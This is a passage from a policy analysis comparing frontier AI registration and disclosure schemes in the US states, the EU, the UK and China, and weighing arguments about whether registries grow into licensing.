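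McKernon and colleagues kept this structure in 2024 and specified the procedure. Developers would file before public deployment and revisit their entries twice a year. They could group related models into families and maintain entries only for the most capable ones. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover. The design excludes "licensing requirements or mandatory standards", so developers would report the results of the tests they chose to run, and officials would not grade those results.

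Hadfield (2026) restated the case in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* and made its consequences clearer. She wrote that the threshold should mark the point where the government can no longer see what developers are building, which may not be the point where danger begins. She compared a buyer's duty to check that a model is registered with an employer's duty to check that a new hire is allowed to work in the country. Software might check a model's status each time a customer's program calls it.

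If every buyer has to check a model's registration, suspending it "can rapidly halt deployment of a model", as Hadfield put it. She imagined a government doing this after one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its rivals had not yet tested for. The government could stop a model only after launch, though as soon as the next day. Her standard for suspension, "significant enough risks", leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever runs the registry.

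Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, also wrote a far more skeptical Stanford essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, with Guha, Lawrence and others. They doubted that regulators could verify developers' filings without in-depth audits. They cited the US registry of clinical trials, where almost 55 percent of a sample of trials had broken federal reporting rules. Officials had avoided imposing penalties, which could reach thousands of dollars a day. AI developers could also tune a model to fall just short of the threshold for registration, much as Nvidia designed slower chips to stay under American export limits. Better training methods also let small models match larger ones, so a threshold based on size soon misses some of the models it was meant to catch.

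### What American developers have to file

The United States had a federal reporting rule for less than fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model, and the results of their red-teaming. The order did not say which tests to run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary program for the government to test powerful models thirty days before release, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*.

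State laws now impose the binding duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act requires the same documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

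New York, unlike California, also created a register. Early in 2026, Hadfield had called it "striking" that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and risks a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

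Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that New York's online portal opened on November 10, 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

New York registers companies, and none of the items listed in Section 1428 describes a model. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper had similarly argued that frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than models or uses. The state learns about models through separate reports. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, large developers must send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with fifteen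 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note.

### The European and British registers

The European Union's AI Act has two schemes. One, under Article 52, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission publishes a list of these models but omits trade secrets. This scheme is much closer to what Hadfield and colleagues wanted than the 2023 draft they criticized.

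The Act's database instead covers high-risk systems, meaning AI for listed uses such as hiring or border control. Providers register these systems before selling them, and public bodies register their use. Most entries will be public, but those for policing and migration will not. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

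Neither scheme makes a frontier developer wait for permission. But Article 93 lets the Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model already on the market, so EU law already has a version of Hadfield's off-switch, although this power does not depend on registration.

The UK's register is of little use for frontier AI because it covers only central government, so a private company can release a model without appearing in it. Departments publish two tiers of information about the algorithms they use, a plain summary and a more detailed account that includes risks and impact assessments. Pi and colleagues found that no regulator reviews the entries and departments face no penalty for failing to update them. The register is more open than China's because the public can search it.

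| Scheme | Who files | Trigger | What they disclose | Who can see it | Can the state refuse release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, large-model filing | Companies serving the public | Opening a generative AI service | Self-assessment, test questions, blocked keywords, access for testers | Officials; the public sees a brief entry | Yes, in practice |
| Hadfield and colleagues (proposal) | Developers | Deploying a model above GPT-4's level | Size, training methods, data, known capabilities | Government | No, but it can cancel a registration |
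| McKernon and colleagues (proposal) | Developers | Deploying a model beyond the best of 2024 | The above, plus computing power, security and test results | Mainly government | No |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Developers | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Training activity, security, red-teaming results | Federal government | No |
| EU, largest models | Developers | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission; technical documents on request | Commission; the public sees a list of models | No, but it can demand withdrawal |
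| EU, high-risk database | Providers and public bodies | Selling or using AI for listed purposes | Provider, purpose and status of the system | Mostly public | Not through the database |
| UK | Central government bodies | Using an algorithmic tool | Purpose, operation, risks | Public | No |
| California | Large developers | Releasing a model above 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, transparency report, incidents | Public, except reports to the state | No |
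| New York | Large developers | As in California, plus registration of the company | As in California, plus owners and contacts | As in California, plus a public list of developers | No power stated |

### One chatbot under each scheme

Suppose a private American company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it in February 2027.

The company would first have to notify the European Commission, within two weeks of learning that the training would pass 10²⁵ operations and probably months before the chatbot was ready. By January 1 it would also need a disclosure statement on file in New York. On or before the release date, it would publish a transparency report that met both New York's and California's rules, with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It could then launch without waiting for an answer. The US federal government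 might offer to test the chatbot before launch, and the company could decline. In the UK it would file nothing, though a government department that adopted the chatbot might have to publish a record of it.

Under either proposed registry, the company would also have to describe the model to the government before launch, and its business customers would have to check that it had. In China, the company could not open the chatbot to the public until the CAC's testers were satisfied.

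New York's law would not apply to a startup that builds a tutoring app on this chatbot, because the startup would not be a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the term excludes companies that only use or build on other developers' models. Under Hadfield's plan, the startup would have to check that the model was registered. In China, it would have to register the app itself with the local CAC office.

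New York's register would record who owns the company but nothing about the model's training data, which China's form covers. New York's law concerns deaths and billion-dollar damage from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while China's standard deals mainly with what a chatbot says.

### Sheehan's case and the objections to it

Sheehan argued in July 2023 that countries can learn from a rule's structure and technical feasibility even if they disagree with its content. Disclosure forms, model audits and performance standards can serve censorship in one country and democratic oversight of automated decisions in another. By watching China try them, officials elsewhere could learn "what is possible and what might be pointless". He made a similar case in *Foreign Policy* that year, and Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China* quoted it in support of talks with Chinese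 regulators.

Sheehan also complained that Americans who discussed China's rules mostly used them as a political prop. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had called the rules a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival write the rules for everyone. Sheehan replied that China had little interest in writing the world's rules. It had started with recommendation algorithms, which were not a major topic in the global debate, and its regulation on them never used the term "artificial intelligence". This is good evidence about China's motives, but it only partly answers Schumer, because Sheehan also expected the rules to spread abroad through Chinese exports.

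*The Cafeteria Approach*, a post on the blog The Glittering Eye, attacked the Foreign Policy article. It argued that a country cannot pick parts of another's system as if from a cafeteria counter. China has no independent courts, and the state controls internet access. Sheehan had praised China for issuing narrow rules and revising them quickly, but the post predicted that American courts would block such an approach "at every step". It also defended Schumer's plan for a single comprehensive law, arguing that he would probably get only one chance to pass anything.

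A reader commented below the post that learning from a policy is very different from copying it, and that China might be most useful as an example of what to avoid. A contributor to ChinaFile's June 2026 discussion, *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, similarly argued that China may show "which levers work and which don't", even to governments with other goals. Studying a rule does not commit anyone to adopting it, so these comments answer the general objection, but they do not address the point about courts, which matters more for a registry than the post's author seems to have noticed.

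American states have since done something close to what Sheehan recommended. California passed a narrow law, New York adopted the main documents from California's law and added a register, and Illinois added audits. Congress has passed no comprehensive law. Nothing suggests that the states learned this approach from China.

The most common objection concerns competition. Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* cites Sheehan on information control and argues that such control and innovation are "not naturally compatible". American opponents of regulation usually argue instead that rules at home would hand the lead to China. Trump gave that reason when he canceled an earlier version of his 2026 order hours before the signing, whereas Schumer had cited China in 2023 as a reason to regulate.

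Supporters of regulation have answered with two incompatible accounts of China. In 2023 Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the fear overblown because Chinese AI lagged behind and depended on American research, according to CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. Three years later Sheehan argued that China had largely caught up while subject to the world's most burdensome AI rules. Sheehan's account fits events better, since China's best models are now only months behind.

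Sheehan acknowledged that the rules hindered some companies, which waited months for approval or gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. He credited China's progress mainly to its researchers and large technology companies, and said that regulation had not caused it. His evidence shows that a country can regulate heavily and still compete, but not how much faster China would have moved without the rules. The CAC had also made its final generative AI regulation much less restrictive than the draft.

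Licensing itself also drew objections. It had prominent supporters in Washington in 2023, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who proposed an independent body to license advanced models. But Guha and colleagues warned that licensing, like onerous registration, could protect established companies from competition. The Chinese companies that gave up are some evidence for this. New York addresses the problem by registering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the burden falls on established companies.

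There is little sign that opponents of California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that preceded SB 53, cited China's registry as a warning, although Bit Wise drew the comparison in the title of an article, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He did not mention China.

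### Whether a registry can stay a registry

China's experience makes it hard to promise that registration will go no further. The 2022 rules let officials refuse a filing only if it was incomplete, and the CAC got around that limit by adding the large-model filing.

Western supporters of registration have not promised that it would stay small. Hadfield and colleagues left room for licensing to follow, and Sheehan's description of registration as scaffolding implies that more will be built on it. Existing American registration schemes also differ in whether they require approval. Hadfield lists pesticide registration among her precedents, but it is effectively a license because, as Guha and colleagues point out, the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before agreeing to register it. Medical devices have a tiered system much like China's, in which every manufacturer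 registers but only the riskier devices need approval before sale.

New York's law also leaves some room for its requirements to expand. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which is as open-ended as the "other such information" in China's Article 24. The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks and insurers and has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

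Registration schemes do not inevitably grow into licensing. Even in China, the original algorithm filing is still largely a formality for thousands of products. The American reporting rule of 2023 never became a licensing requirement, and a new president revoked it by executive order.

Independent courts, the reason The Glittering Eye gave for ignoring China, are also the best reason to expect a different outcome in New York. If the office refused to accept a complete statement, or demanded that a chatbot pass a political test first, the developer could sue, and the state would have to show where the law allowed it. The attorney general must also go to court to collect the law's larger fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In China, the remedy Bit Wise heard of was to adjust the model and try again.

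Courts can keep an agency within its law, but legislators can still change that law. From January 2028, New York's office must send legislators an annual report with any changes it recommends to the act.
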